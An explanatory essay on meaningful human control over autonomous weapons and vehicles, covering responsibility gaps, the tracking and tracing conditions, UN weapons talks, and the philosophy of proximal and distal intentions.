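# Meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and the role of proximal and distal intentions

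## What is meaningful human control over an autonomous system?

Meaningful human control over a system is control that leaves some person properly responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from diplomatic arguments about weapons that select targets by themselves. Philosophers have since built a theory of it, drawn mostly from older work on free will and action, that is meant to cover cars, hospital robots and other machines as well. One version of the theory judges control by how well a machine's behaviour fits human aims. That version has to account for the difference between a proximal intention (to do something now) and a distal intention (to do something later, usually as part of a larger plan).

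The idea of meaningful human control responds to the problem that a machine can do harm that no one chose at the moment it happened. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon, it fires when its sensors match an object to a stored description of a target. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The problem also arises on ordinary roads. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions a driver who died in 2016 in a car in autonomous mode. The software had classified a large white truck ahead as a piece of the sky, and the car hit the truck although neither the driver nor the engineers had decided that it should.

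### Autonomous systems and the responsibility gap

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out some of its behaviour without a person directing each step. Systems vary in how much they do on their own. For cars, SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself wherever a person could). At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and adjusts speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take the wheel when the car signals. A Level 4 car does not need a driver ready to take over, as long as it stays within the area and weather conditions its makers specify. The car in the 2016 crash was Level 2, so a person was nominally supervising it the whole time.

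A sociotechnical system is a machine together with its users, makers, rules and surroundings. For a car, these include the driver, the manufacturer, the licensing office, traffic law and the road. Control is a property of the whole system, so two identical cars can differ in whether anyone controls them if only one has a trained driver.

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a system causes harm and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in a 2004 article on learning machines. People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person knows, or ought to know, what the machine will do, and can do something about it. Matthias pointed out that when a machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour comes to depend on what it has encountered since it left the factory. Neither the maker nor the operator can foresee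 all of that behaviour, even in principle, and it seems unjust to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who could be held responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes, and the more freedom the weapon has, the less its choices reflect theirs. The officer who sent it out did not pick the target. Nobody can punish the weapon itself in any sense that would satisfy a victim. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to answer for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

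A law that made the commander, or the owner of the car, liable whatever happens would not be enough to close the responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven grant that some law already works this way. Strict liability, for instance, requires only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm. But criminal responsibility, the kind people care about most after a death, usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Assigning it to someone who had none of these would be unfair and probably hard to enforce in court, so the person the law names must have had some real control. Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of responsibility gap, of which the gap in blame is only one.

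### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and has asked for such control over each individual attack. In their 2016 briefing paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 traced this demand to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding what is going on, doesn't have control in a sense worth defending. Roff and Moyes acknowledged that the word "meaningful" mostly serves as a reminder that states still have to agree on what it covers. They suggested that people have more control when the technology is predictable,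 reliable and transparent, when users have accurate information about it and about where it will operate, when someone can act and intervene in time, and when someone is accountable afterwards.

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of 18 December 2025, would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2025), which has consistently called for meaningful human control, described this as a related concept. As part of the requirement, states should limit the types of target,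 the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time. The weapon must not be able to change its own mission significantly without human intervention.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the states kept the point that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability after some of them, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. Predictability and reliability come first on Roff and Moyes's list, so removing them was a substantive change.

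In November the treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with the result, and gave itself two more years. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding. The expert group now has a mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) makes clear that this could still mean a binding protocol.

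So far, the diplomats have lists of measures. The lists are useful, but an engineer can't tell from them why these measures were chosen over others, or what would count as the equivalent for a car. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and so could not work out which regulations and design guidelines followed from it. They tried to supply that theory in their article, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

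### Guidance control

One account of meaningful human control draws on the free will debate, in which philosophers have long asked what sort of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Incompatibilists think responsibility requires a special power to escape the causes that bear on us, such as genes, upbringing and circumstance. Among them, libertarians believe that people have this power, while sceptics believe that nobody has it and that nobody is ever really responsible. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have ordinary causes.

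These views have different implications for autonomous systems. Compatibilism bases responsibility on how a decision comes about, which can be examined even when a machine carries out part of the process. If responsibility instead depended on an exclusively human power to defy causation, it might seem to disappear whenever a person handed a decision to a machine. If the sceptics are right, there was never any responsibility to protect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they take no side on compatibilism itself, but they use one compatibilist theory because it looks like a good place to start.

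John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza present the theory in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They call the relevant kind of control "guidance control". A person has it over an action when the mechanism that leads to the action is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. They use "mechanism" loosely, to mean whatever process in fact produces the action, such as careful deliberation, habit or a compulsion.

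Responsiveness has two parts, recognising reasons and reacting to them. An agoraphobic might look out of the window and see someone in the street who needs help. She could help without serious risk and knows that she ought to, but her phobia makes it extremely hard for her to act on that reason. The mechanism that keeps her indoors therefore fails the second part of the test. Potent drugs, brain lesions and addiction can produce similar failures, and some of them may also prevent the person from recognising the reason. The test is about what the mechanism would do if circumstances were different, and it does not require that the person could have made them different.

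For Fischer and Ravizza, a "moderately" reasons-responsive mechanism must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern over a range of cases, but it only has to react to a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. They think that someone who would act on one good reason has shown that she can act on others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paraphrase is stricter, requiring the agent to be able to recognise strong reasons and act on them "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances". The stricter reading is surely the better one for machines, because a car that would brake for one imaginable pedestrian is not necessarily under control.

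The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which Fischer and Ravizza explain in terms of taking responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may have moral reactions to her because of those effects. Both beliefs must be based on her evidence in an appropriate way. A person who settles an important matter with a coin toss meets this condition, because she knowingly chose a random method and can't deny that the choice was hers. A victim of brainwashing or subliminal persuasion doesn't meet it, even if she now responds to reasons as flexibly as anyone else, because she has good grounds for refusing to regard the process as hers.

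So far, the account concerns a single human mind. To apply it to weapons and cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven appeal to philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into the tools a person uses. If so, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and the two conditions apply to the whole mechanism, including the machine. A reader who doubts that anyone's mind extends into a missile can probably still accept this step. They need only agree that people act by means of machines, and be willing to ask about the whole arrangement what Fischer and Ravizza ask about a brain.

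### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, which requires a system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. They take the term and its logic from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

Nozick wanted to know what separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. You go to the kitchen for coffee. Meanwhile it starts to rain, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final, which Federer also won. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off, and conclude that he is the champion. As it happens, play resumes and he wins. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, yet you did not know. Nozick's diagnosis is that if Federer had lost, you would have gone on believing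 that he had won. Besides being true, a belief must therefore satisfy two conditionals:

- If P were not the case, the person would not believe that P.
- If P were the case, the person would believe that P.

The "were" and "would" matter because Nozick's conditionals are about what would happen in situations close to the actual one. In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is, so we can't learn from that kind of conditional how the belief is connected to the world. Your belief about Federer fails the first of Nozick's conditionals. The mercury in a thermometer satisfies both for temperature, or something very like them, because it would have been lower if the room had been colder.

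A system that a soldier uses to find out whether there are children near a target can track facts as a believer does. It tracks them if it would report children when there were some and would not when there were none. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a second relation, between the system and people's reasons. If the commander's moral reasons were different, the system would behave differently. In their example, the site turns out to have no children, only young men carrying explosives, whom the law may allow the commander to attack. Her reasons change with the facts, and the system has to accommodate the change. A system under meaningful human control must track both the facts and these reasons. It must be, in their words, "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect.

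A car is responsive in this sense if it slows down where people have reason to want it to, such as near a school, and would not do so if they had no such reason. The car does not have to understand anything, and the two philosophers say explicitly that they require no general capacity for moral understanding.

Their best illustration of failure is a machine-learning program that learned to sort photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures in its training set had snow in the background and the husky pictures did not. The program was sorting pictures by snow, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, which is why tracking has to depend on what would happen in cases that haven't come up yet.

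Meaningful human control does not require a system to respond perfectly. Programs of this sort work with probabilities and will sometimes be wrong, so people have to set a threshold for how reliable a response must be, given the system's purpose. A robot in a hospital, for example, should arguably be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. What a system tracks can also depend on who is using it. If a fuel gauge always shows ten per cent more than is in the tank, it tracks the fuel level well enough for a crew who know about the bias and correct for it, but the same gauge doesn't do so for a new crew who haven't been told.

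It also follows that one can improve tracking without touching the machine. Imagine a vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Its designers could try to make it better at this. Or the city could give it a separate lane, where it never meets them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count both as ways of bringing the vehicle under control, which is consistent, given that they are assessing the sociotechnical system. (It may also strike some cyclists as letting the vehicle off lightly.)

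The definition requires the system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. They could be those of the driver, designers, programmers or legislators. An automated car should follow the traffic code, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric reading of them. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control even when it does not follow the wishes of the person sitting in it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the choice of people and reasons to be made case by case. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later proposed a proximity scale, which orders reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. Under both approaches, somebody has to make a moral judgement about which reasons are relevant before anyone can say whether the system tracks them. Two people might therefore agree on every fact about a car and still disagree about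 whether it is under control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this, but it is a drawback for anyone who hoped that an inspector could simply measure control.

### Tracing

A system could satisfy the tracking condition by behaving just as people have reason to want, even if no one understood it or felt answerable for it. The second condition, tracing, rules this out. It derives from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism that produces an action be the agent's own.

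A drunk driver can be responsible for a crash even though he was in no state to respond to reasons when it happened, and so may seem to have lacked the control that responsibility requires. His responsibility traces back to his decision to drink, which he made while sober and knowing that he would be driving. The same method would clear him if someone else had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, because responsibility would then trace back to that person.

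In the standard examples, a failure is traced back through the life of one individual. With an autonomous system, it has to be traced through many people and some machinery. Van den Hoven had discussed the case of an airline pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system, which pilots normally defer to in a split-second emergency. The pilot has a duty to check beforehand that his equipment will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, the failure traces back to him. But he can't check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did poor work that he had no way of detecting, the failure traces back to that person instead. Designers therefore also have a duty not to make it impossible, or unreasonably hard, for users to find out what a system can and cannot do.

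Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, tracing holds when at least one person involved in designing or using the system meets both of the following requirements.

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward her because of how the system affects the world and because of her role in it.

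The first requirement is about technical understanding and the second about one's own responsibility. It is important that the same person meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that the commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do accept responsibility, but they have had too little training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Together the two groups have the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but no single person has both. This creates a responsibility gap, even though nobody meant any harm or concealed anything.

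This also shows that tracing can help prevent accidents, as well as help people find someone to blame afterwards. A person who knows a system's limits and knows that she will be responsible for its failures has both the information and the motive to prevent them.

### Where the two conditions come apart

A driverless shuttle that carries staff around a hospital site can satisfy tracking but fail tracing. The shuttle gives way to ambulances, and would still do so if they used another gate. It also stops for people on the crossings and slows down on the ward side at night. In all the situations that arise on the site in summer, its behaviour responds to the relevant reasons, so it satisfies tracking. But the engineers who built it know that its sensors fail in snow, and they consider the decision to run it the hospital's responsibility. The hospital's transport manager accepts that responsibility,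 but the engineers never told her about the snow and she couldn't have learned about it from the manual. The shuttle fails tracing because no one both knows its limits and accepts responsibility for running it. This does no harm in summer, but in the December snow the shuttle will fail tracking too, and the manager won't know that she should take it off the road.

The reverse case arises when the shuttle has a different defect and the manager knows about it. Suppose the shuttle learned to detect people from footage of a building site where everyone wore a reflective vest. Like the wolf program, it picked up the wrong feature, so it brakes for vests. The manager has read the test report and knows that the shuttle may not stop for a patient in a dressing gown, and that people will rightly blame her if it hits one. She runs it anyway because the timetable is tight. Tracing is fully satisfied,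 but tracking is not, because the shuttle's behaviour varies with clothing, which has nothing to do with the reason to stop for a patient. Like the drunk driver, she is responsible for the outcome but does not have the system under control when it matters.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a commander who knows that her autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They say that this weapon meets both conditions. It responds to the wrong reasons, but they are the relevant agent's reasons, and it is sensitive to exactly the features of the battlefield that she wants it to detect. They conclude that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be good but not sufficient, because controllers can be wicked.

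That seems right about wickedness, but it raises the question of why the shuttle doesn't track its manager's reasons, since she wants to keep to the timetable and the shuttle does. One answer is that the commander wants the unlawful result, whereas the manager has no wish to run over patients and would call it a malfunction if it happened. Another is that the reasons that count on a hospital site are the ones in the traffic rules and the safety code, whatever the manager's priorities are. On both answers the shuttle fails to track the relevant reasons, but the second would also count against the commander's weapon, since the laws of war are surely relevant on a battlefield. The 2018 article leaves both answers open. The choice between them depends largely on whether "relevant reasons" means the aims that people actually have or the considerations that ought to guide them.

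### A person in the loop

On this theory, having a human "in the loop", which is many people's first idea of human control, is neither enough for meaningful human control nor always needed. A human is in the loop when they take part in the process as it happens and approve or stop what the machine does.

Having a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful control, because a person can be present and active without being able to do the things that matter. She may influence one part of the process but not the morally important part. She may have too little information or too few options, as with the operator in a description by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on. Even with enough information and options, she may not be psychologically able to respond well in the time available, or she may misjudge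 what the machine can do. The driver of a Level 2 car is in the loop by definition, but that doesn't mean he can notice in time that his car has mistaken a truck for the sky. If he can't, his presence adds little control and mainly gives others someone to blame.

The claim that a person in the loop is not always necessary is more controversial. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control only if a human operator makes a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda argues that no operator needs to take part at the attack stage if the commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. In his view, commanders who follow such a procedure will send the weapon only into situations where it will behave as they intend, and if they send it elsewhere, they are clearly at fault. He thinks there is no responsibility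 gap in either case.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an event in the morally relevant sense without being close to it in time or space, and neither tracking nor tracing requires closeness. But they think Roorda is far too confident about existing procedures. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, of what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and explosive power compared with human-operated arms; whether civilians may be present; whether the weapon can comply with humanitarian law on that particular battlefield; whether the mission calls for closer human supervision; whether her staff could deactivate the weapon at once; whether the enemy could tamper with its software; and how well trained its operators are. Requiring a general to weigh all this does not make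 her able to do so. There is also some evidence that people who rely on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results, which would undermine the second requirement of tracing however strict the rule is.

The same disagreement has come up at the UN talks. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group asked delegations in 2025 whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect, for example exercised before the weapon selects and engages a target. When the group finished its work, Turkey's delegate said that his country does not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

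Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the robots of their day could not follow the reasoning about necessity, proportionality and combatant status that international law requires. Nor could those robots adjust to a battlefield where a civilian may or may not be taking part in armed resistance. In their view, a weapon with these limitations would be outside meaningful human control if it could start an attack unsupervised on such a battlefield. They leave open that a future weapon might be under meaningful human control, given better technology, better institutions and narrow limits on its use. They suggest in a footnote that some defensive systems may already be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

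## What is the difference between a proximal and a distal intention?

The tracking condition ties a system's behaviour to people's reasons, and a person usually acts on several reasons at once. The distinction between proximal and distal intentions helps to sort these reasons by whether they concern the present moment or later. A driver who intends to brake now for the red light ahead has a proximal intention. Her intention to collect her son from football at six is distal.

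The terms "proximal intention" and "distal intention" are Alfred Mele's. Michael Bratman distinguishes present-directed from future-directed intentions, and John Searle distinguishes intentions in action from prior intentions. Their theories differ, but all three draw the distinction in roughly the same place. Keestra (2014) points out in *Sculpting the space of actions* that Mele plays down the differences, remarking only that "terminology varies".

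### One word, three uses

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes between doing something intentionally, doing it with a further intention, and intending to do something without having taken any step towards it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) gives the examples of opening a door, entering a flat in order to steal, and intending to go to the cinema tonight. Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" simply has three meanings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task of the philosophy of intention is still to explain what the three uses have in common.

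Anscombe's test for intentional action is whether a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". The description of the action therefore matters, since someone may know what she is doing under one description but not another. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply to poison the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives the intention with which he does the previous thing. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, notes that this order reverses the one in which a person reasons when planning. The poisoner would start with the deaths he wants to cause and work back to moving his arm.

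Anscombe also considered a pumper who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She thought this wasn't the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, though she also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead holds that this man poisons the household intentionally, even though he doesn't intend to. Side effects that people foresee but don't care about remain a hard case.

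Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who comes home and flips a light switch. In doing so, the man turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted this as one action with four true descriptions, and the man acts intentionally under only some of them. Similarly, a driver who steers right may also be leaving the motorway, going home and getting an early night before work. If asked what she intends, she can therefore give several correct answers, some about the next moment and others about tomorrow.

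In 1963, Davidson thought there was no need for a separate mental state of intending. To say with what intention a person acted was to redescribe her action in terms of something she wanted and her belief that the action would serve it. This account didn't cover intentions for the future. Someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, and then there is no action to redescribe. Davidson accepted such "pure intending" in 1978, and added that if the state exists before the action begins, nothing stops us from thinking that it is also there during the action.

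### Why people settle things in advance

In *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), Bratman observed that it sounds odd to say that I intend to start my car while I am starting it, and took this as a hint that we should try to understand intentions for the future first. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives two reasons why people form such intentions instead of waiting to decide when the time comes. Thinking takes time and effort, so people can't do all of it at the moment of action. They also have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what other people are doing.

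His main example is a plan to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Like most plans, it is partial, and he fills in the rest as the day approaches. Four features make the plan useful to someone with limited time to think.

A plan controls conduct because an intention normally settles what a person will do when the time comes, whereas a desire is only one consideration among others. If Bratman plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will at least try to take one, without having to persuade himself again. People can therefore deliberate in advance about what to do in situations where they will have no time to think.

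A distal intention also resists reconsideration. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she stopped to compare the two, she might well choose the quartet. But comparing them would take time and effort, and she may have arranged dinner and her journey home around the play. Bratman concludes that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if one would reasonably have dropped it on reconsideration. She must reconsider, however, if she comes to believe that the plan is impossible. In less drastic cases, people mostly rely on habit in whether they reconsider, since deliberating about that every time would be unmanageable. Bratman counts such habits as reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. Davidson had compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" on what now seems best, and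 Bratman thought this comparison obscured the value of leaving things settled.

Intentions, unlike desires, must be consistent. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. A person's intentions must fit with one another and with her beliefs, or she can't base further plans on them. This requirement saves her work by ruling out some options before she has to weigh them. For example, because Bratman intends to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, he needn't consider taking the afternoon limousine to the airport.

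Finally, a person who intends an end must settle on the means in time to use them. The plan to fly home is incoherent if Sunday evening comes and he has no idea how to reach the airport. The plan therefore determines what he must think about next, and with the limousine excluded he has only a cab and a bus to compare. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) bases a design for an artificial agent on this idea, in which a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do.

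Critics have mostly attacked the demands of consistency and coherence. If an intention were itself a reason to act, a person could give herself a reason to do something foolish merely by deciding to do it. Bratman avoids this by denying that intentions are reasons of that sort. He holds that they frame deliberation, and that their authority rests on how well the whole practice of planning serves what we rationally want. This view faces an objection also made to rule-utilitarianism, that following a useful practice may be irrational in a particular case. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, believe that there are no separate demands of consistency and coherence, only the reasons for and against each action. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that desires and beliefs can play every role Bratman gives to intentions. None of these objections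 undermines the distinction between intending to act now and intending to act later, because even if an intention is a desire joined to a belief, the intended act can be due now or later.

### Intentions to act now

Mele's 1992 definition, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio quote, distinguishes proximal intentions, which are for "the specious present", from distal intentions, which are for "the nonimmediate future". The specious present is the short stretch of time we experience as now. *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) counts as proximal both intentions to do something straightaway, such as leave for the pub, and intentions to start something at once, such as swimming a length. It also includes intentions to continue, as when someone thinks about walking out of a film and decides to keep watching. "Now" therefore lasts longer than an instant.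 Even starting a car takes a moment, and Bratman doubts that anyone can intend to perform an instantaneous action.

According to Mele, proximal intentions start, sustain and guide actions. When a driver decides to overtake a lorry, her intention sets her hands moving on the wheel. It keeps her going while she is alongside, where stopping halfway would be dangerous. Because it includes some idea of how overtaking goes, it also lets her correct a drift towards the verge and recognise when she has finished. Her decision at breakfast to be at the sports ground by six could not have done this alone, because it did not include overtaking a lorry and did not apply to that moment. Lumer writes in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions* that many philosophers have accepted this view of intentions as executive states since Bratman's 1987 book popularised it.

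Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, argues that intentions for the present may be superfluous because intentions for the future can fill both roles. If she is right, the driver has one intention throughout, which is inactive during the day and then begins to guide the driver's actions. "Distal" and "proximal" could still name those two phases.

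### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse

Proximal and distal intentions differ in when the act is due. This difference is easily confused with whether an intention is active in the mind. Mele calls an intention occurrent if it is helping to produce the action or something the action needs, or if, roughly, the person is conscious of it. Otherwise it is merely standing. A standing aim, such as a plan, policy or resolution, is one a person keeps over time whether or not she is thinking of it, so it can be occurrent on Monday morning and merely standing by lunch.

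An intention can also concern either a particular act or a general practice. Someone who intends to go home tonight has a plan for one occasion, while someone who intends to go home whenever her parents are ill has a policy. Because a policy covers many occasions, it counts here as proximal when one of them has arrived and as distal when the next is still to come.

The three distinctions cut across one another and yield eight combinations. One driver can supply them all.

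| | A particular act | A policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal and occurrent | She brakes for the red light in front of her. | In heavy traffic, she is keeping two seconds behind the van ahead, as she always does. |
| Proximal and standing | She means to keep watching the cyclist beside her, but a shriek from the back seat has driven him from her mind. | She never answers the phone at the wheel, but it rings and she has picked it up before she thinks. |
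| Distal and occurrent | Over breakfast, she works out how to reach the sports ground by six. | After a scare on the motorway, she resolves to take a break every two hours on long drives. |
| Distal and standing | At noon, deep in a meeting, she still intends to be there at six. | In July, she still intends to fit winter tyres every November, though nothing has reminded her of it. |

Only the second row is doubtful. Mele and colleagues write that under normal conditions all proximal intentions are at work, so an intention can be both proximal and merely standing only if something has gone wrong. The phone policy is fairly easy to accept as an example, because nobody would say that she had given it up. As for the cyclist, if she goes back to watching him without making a new decision, it seems more natural to say that she intended to watch him all along and was distracted than to say that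 she had no intention about him during the shriek.

The table also shows that "distal" doesn't mean "deliberate" and "proximal" doesn't mean "conscious". Her plan at breakfast is fully conscious, though she won't act on it for hours, and she may brake at the light while thinking about something else. A policy isn't just a very distant plan either, because her policy about following distance governs what her foot is doing now.

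### How a distal intention becomes a proximal one

In the simplest case, a person keeps a distal intention until its time comes and then forms a proximal intention to carry it out. In Ann Bumpus's example, Max plans to watch *The X-Files*. He keeps this intention until Sunday night, when it leads to an intention to turn on the television now.

Turning a distal intention into a proximal one takes more than the passage of time. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, describe this step as anchoring a plan in a situation. A driver's distal intention is largely a description, "leave the motorway at the exit for the sports ground", which she could have written down at home. To act on it, she needs a more definite intention that refers to what is in front of her, such as to take this exit now, through the gap behind that white van. She forms it by combining the plan with what she sees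 and what she knows she can do at the wheel. Some proximal intentions don't come from a distal one. If a dog runs into the road, she intends to brake but had no earlier plan to do so.

The step from a distal intention to a proximal one often fails because the agent doesn't notice that the time to act has come. Bratman holds that an intention will normally control an agent's conduct when she sees that this time has arrived. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, imagines a driver who misses a clearly marked exit, even with the satellite navigation giving directions, because he is looking for a new radio station and listening to the music. He still plans to leave the motorway but doesn't form an intention to leave at that sign.

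She may also anchor the plan in the wrong place. If she mistakes the exit before hers for her own and takes it, she carries out her proximal intention perfectly but drives away from the sports ground. Or she may see the right exit, judge that she ought to take it, and drive on anyway. This failure is weakness of will rather than inattention.

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a partial remedy that he called implementation intentions. These are plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that", which tie an action to a cue that helps the person remember it. The driver could tell herself that when she sees the sign with the football on it, she will leave the radio alone and change lanes. Mylopoulos and Pacherie cite reviews with ample evidence that people who make such plans are more likely to reach their goals than people who only set the goal.

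But it does so more or less automatically, which has its own risks. A lorry may hide the sign. Worse, the sign may appear as expected and prompt her to change lanes when a queue has formed on the slip road and she would do better to go on. A person who plans late can adapt to the circumstances, but she may not be ready in time.

Sometimes what a person intended happens without her carrying out the intention. Bridewell gives the example of Amelia, who plans to give her old coat to charity. Her mother packs it in the donation box without telling her. Amelia looks for the coat, gives up and delivers the box. She has donated the coat, as she intended, but not intentionally, because she didn't know it was in the box.

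### Pacherie's three levels

Elisabeth Pacherie added a third level, the motor intention, below the proximal intention. In her model, which she revised with Myrto Mylopoulos about a decade later, distal, proximal and motor intentions work together to produce an action. A motor intention represents a bodily movement and its immediate goal in a form the motor system can use directly, and much of its content never reaches consciousness.

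On the way to the sports ground, the driver's distal intention is to leave at the right exit and be there by six. Her proximal intention is to move across now, behind the van. Her motor intentions settle how far and how quickly her hands turn the wheel. (John Michon, a traffic psychologist, had already divided driving into three layers in a similar way.)

Each level also has its own kind of control during the action. Motor intentions keep the turn smooth, with corrections too fast and too fine for her to notice. At the proximal level, she watches the situation, and if the van brakes she waits for the next gap. The distal intention keeps the manoeuvre in line with her reasons for it. If the queue on the slip road would make her half an hour late, taking that exit no longer serves her purpose. In Mylopoulos and Pacherie's model, the distal intention remains active during the action, whereas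 they read Bratman as holding that a future-directed intention is replaced by a present-directed one when the time comes. On their model, a person in the middle of an action can therefore have a proximal and a distal intention at work together, and through the distal one she can recognise that what she is doing no longer makes sense.

Information also travels upwards. In Bridewell's example, someone wants a pen from the desk, picks out a particular pen and reaches for it. If she fails to grasp it, she may try a different grip, choose another pen or change the plan. Higher-level purposes also affect the details of movement, since people grasp a cup differently when they mean to drink from it than when they mean to turn it upside down.

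Proximal intentions sometimes have to suppress trained movements. Keestra imagines an opera singer who has sung Don Giovanni many times and flies in for one night with an unfamiliar director, in a staging set among drug dealers in Harlem. Almost every prop and bar of music prompts him to repeat something he did in an earlier production. By studying the stage directions and rehearsing a few scenes, he forms intentions that stop him from repeating those habits.

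The motor level helps with an old problem in the theory of action. John intends to kneel and propose, but when he sees his beloved he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused what he intended, but he collapsed rather than knelt. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that in many such cases the causal chain bypasses the motor intentions through which an intention normally produces a movement.

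Chiara Brozzo objected in 2017 that motor intentions aren't really intentions, because genuine intentions are open to consciousness, connect with a person's other attitudes and have to be consistent with them, and states of the motor system don't meet these conditions. Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that they are using the word "intention" loosely. But they reply that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly, because proximal intentions limit which motor intentions a person forms and the higher levels normally catch a movement that goes wrong. That reply seems reasonable, and the remaining disagreement is mainly about what to call these states.

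### Do people recognise proximal intentions?

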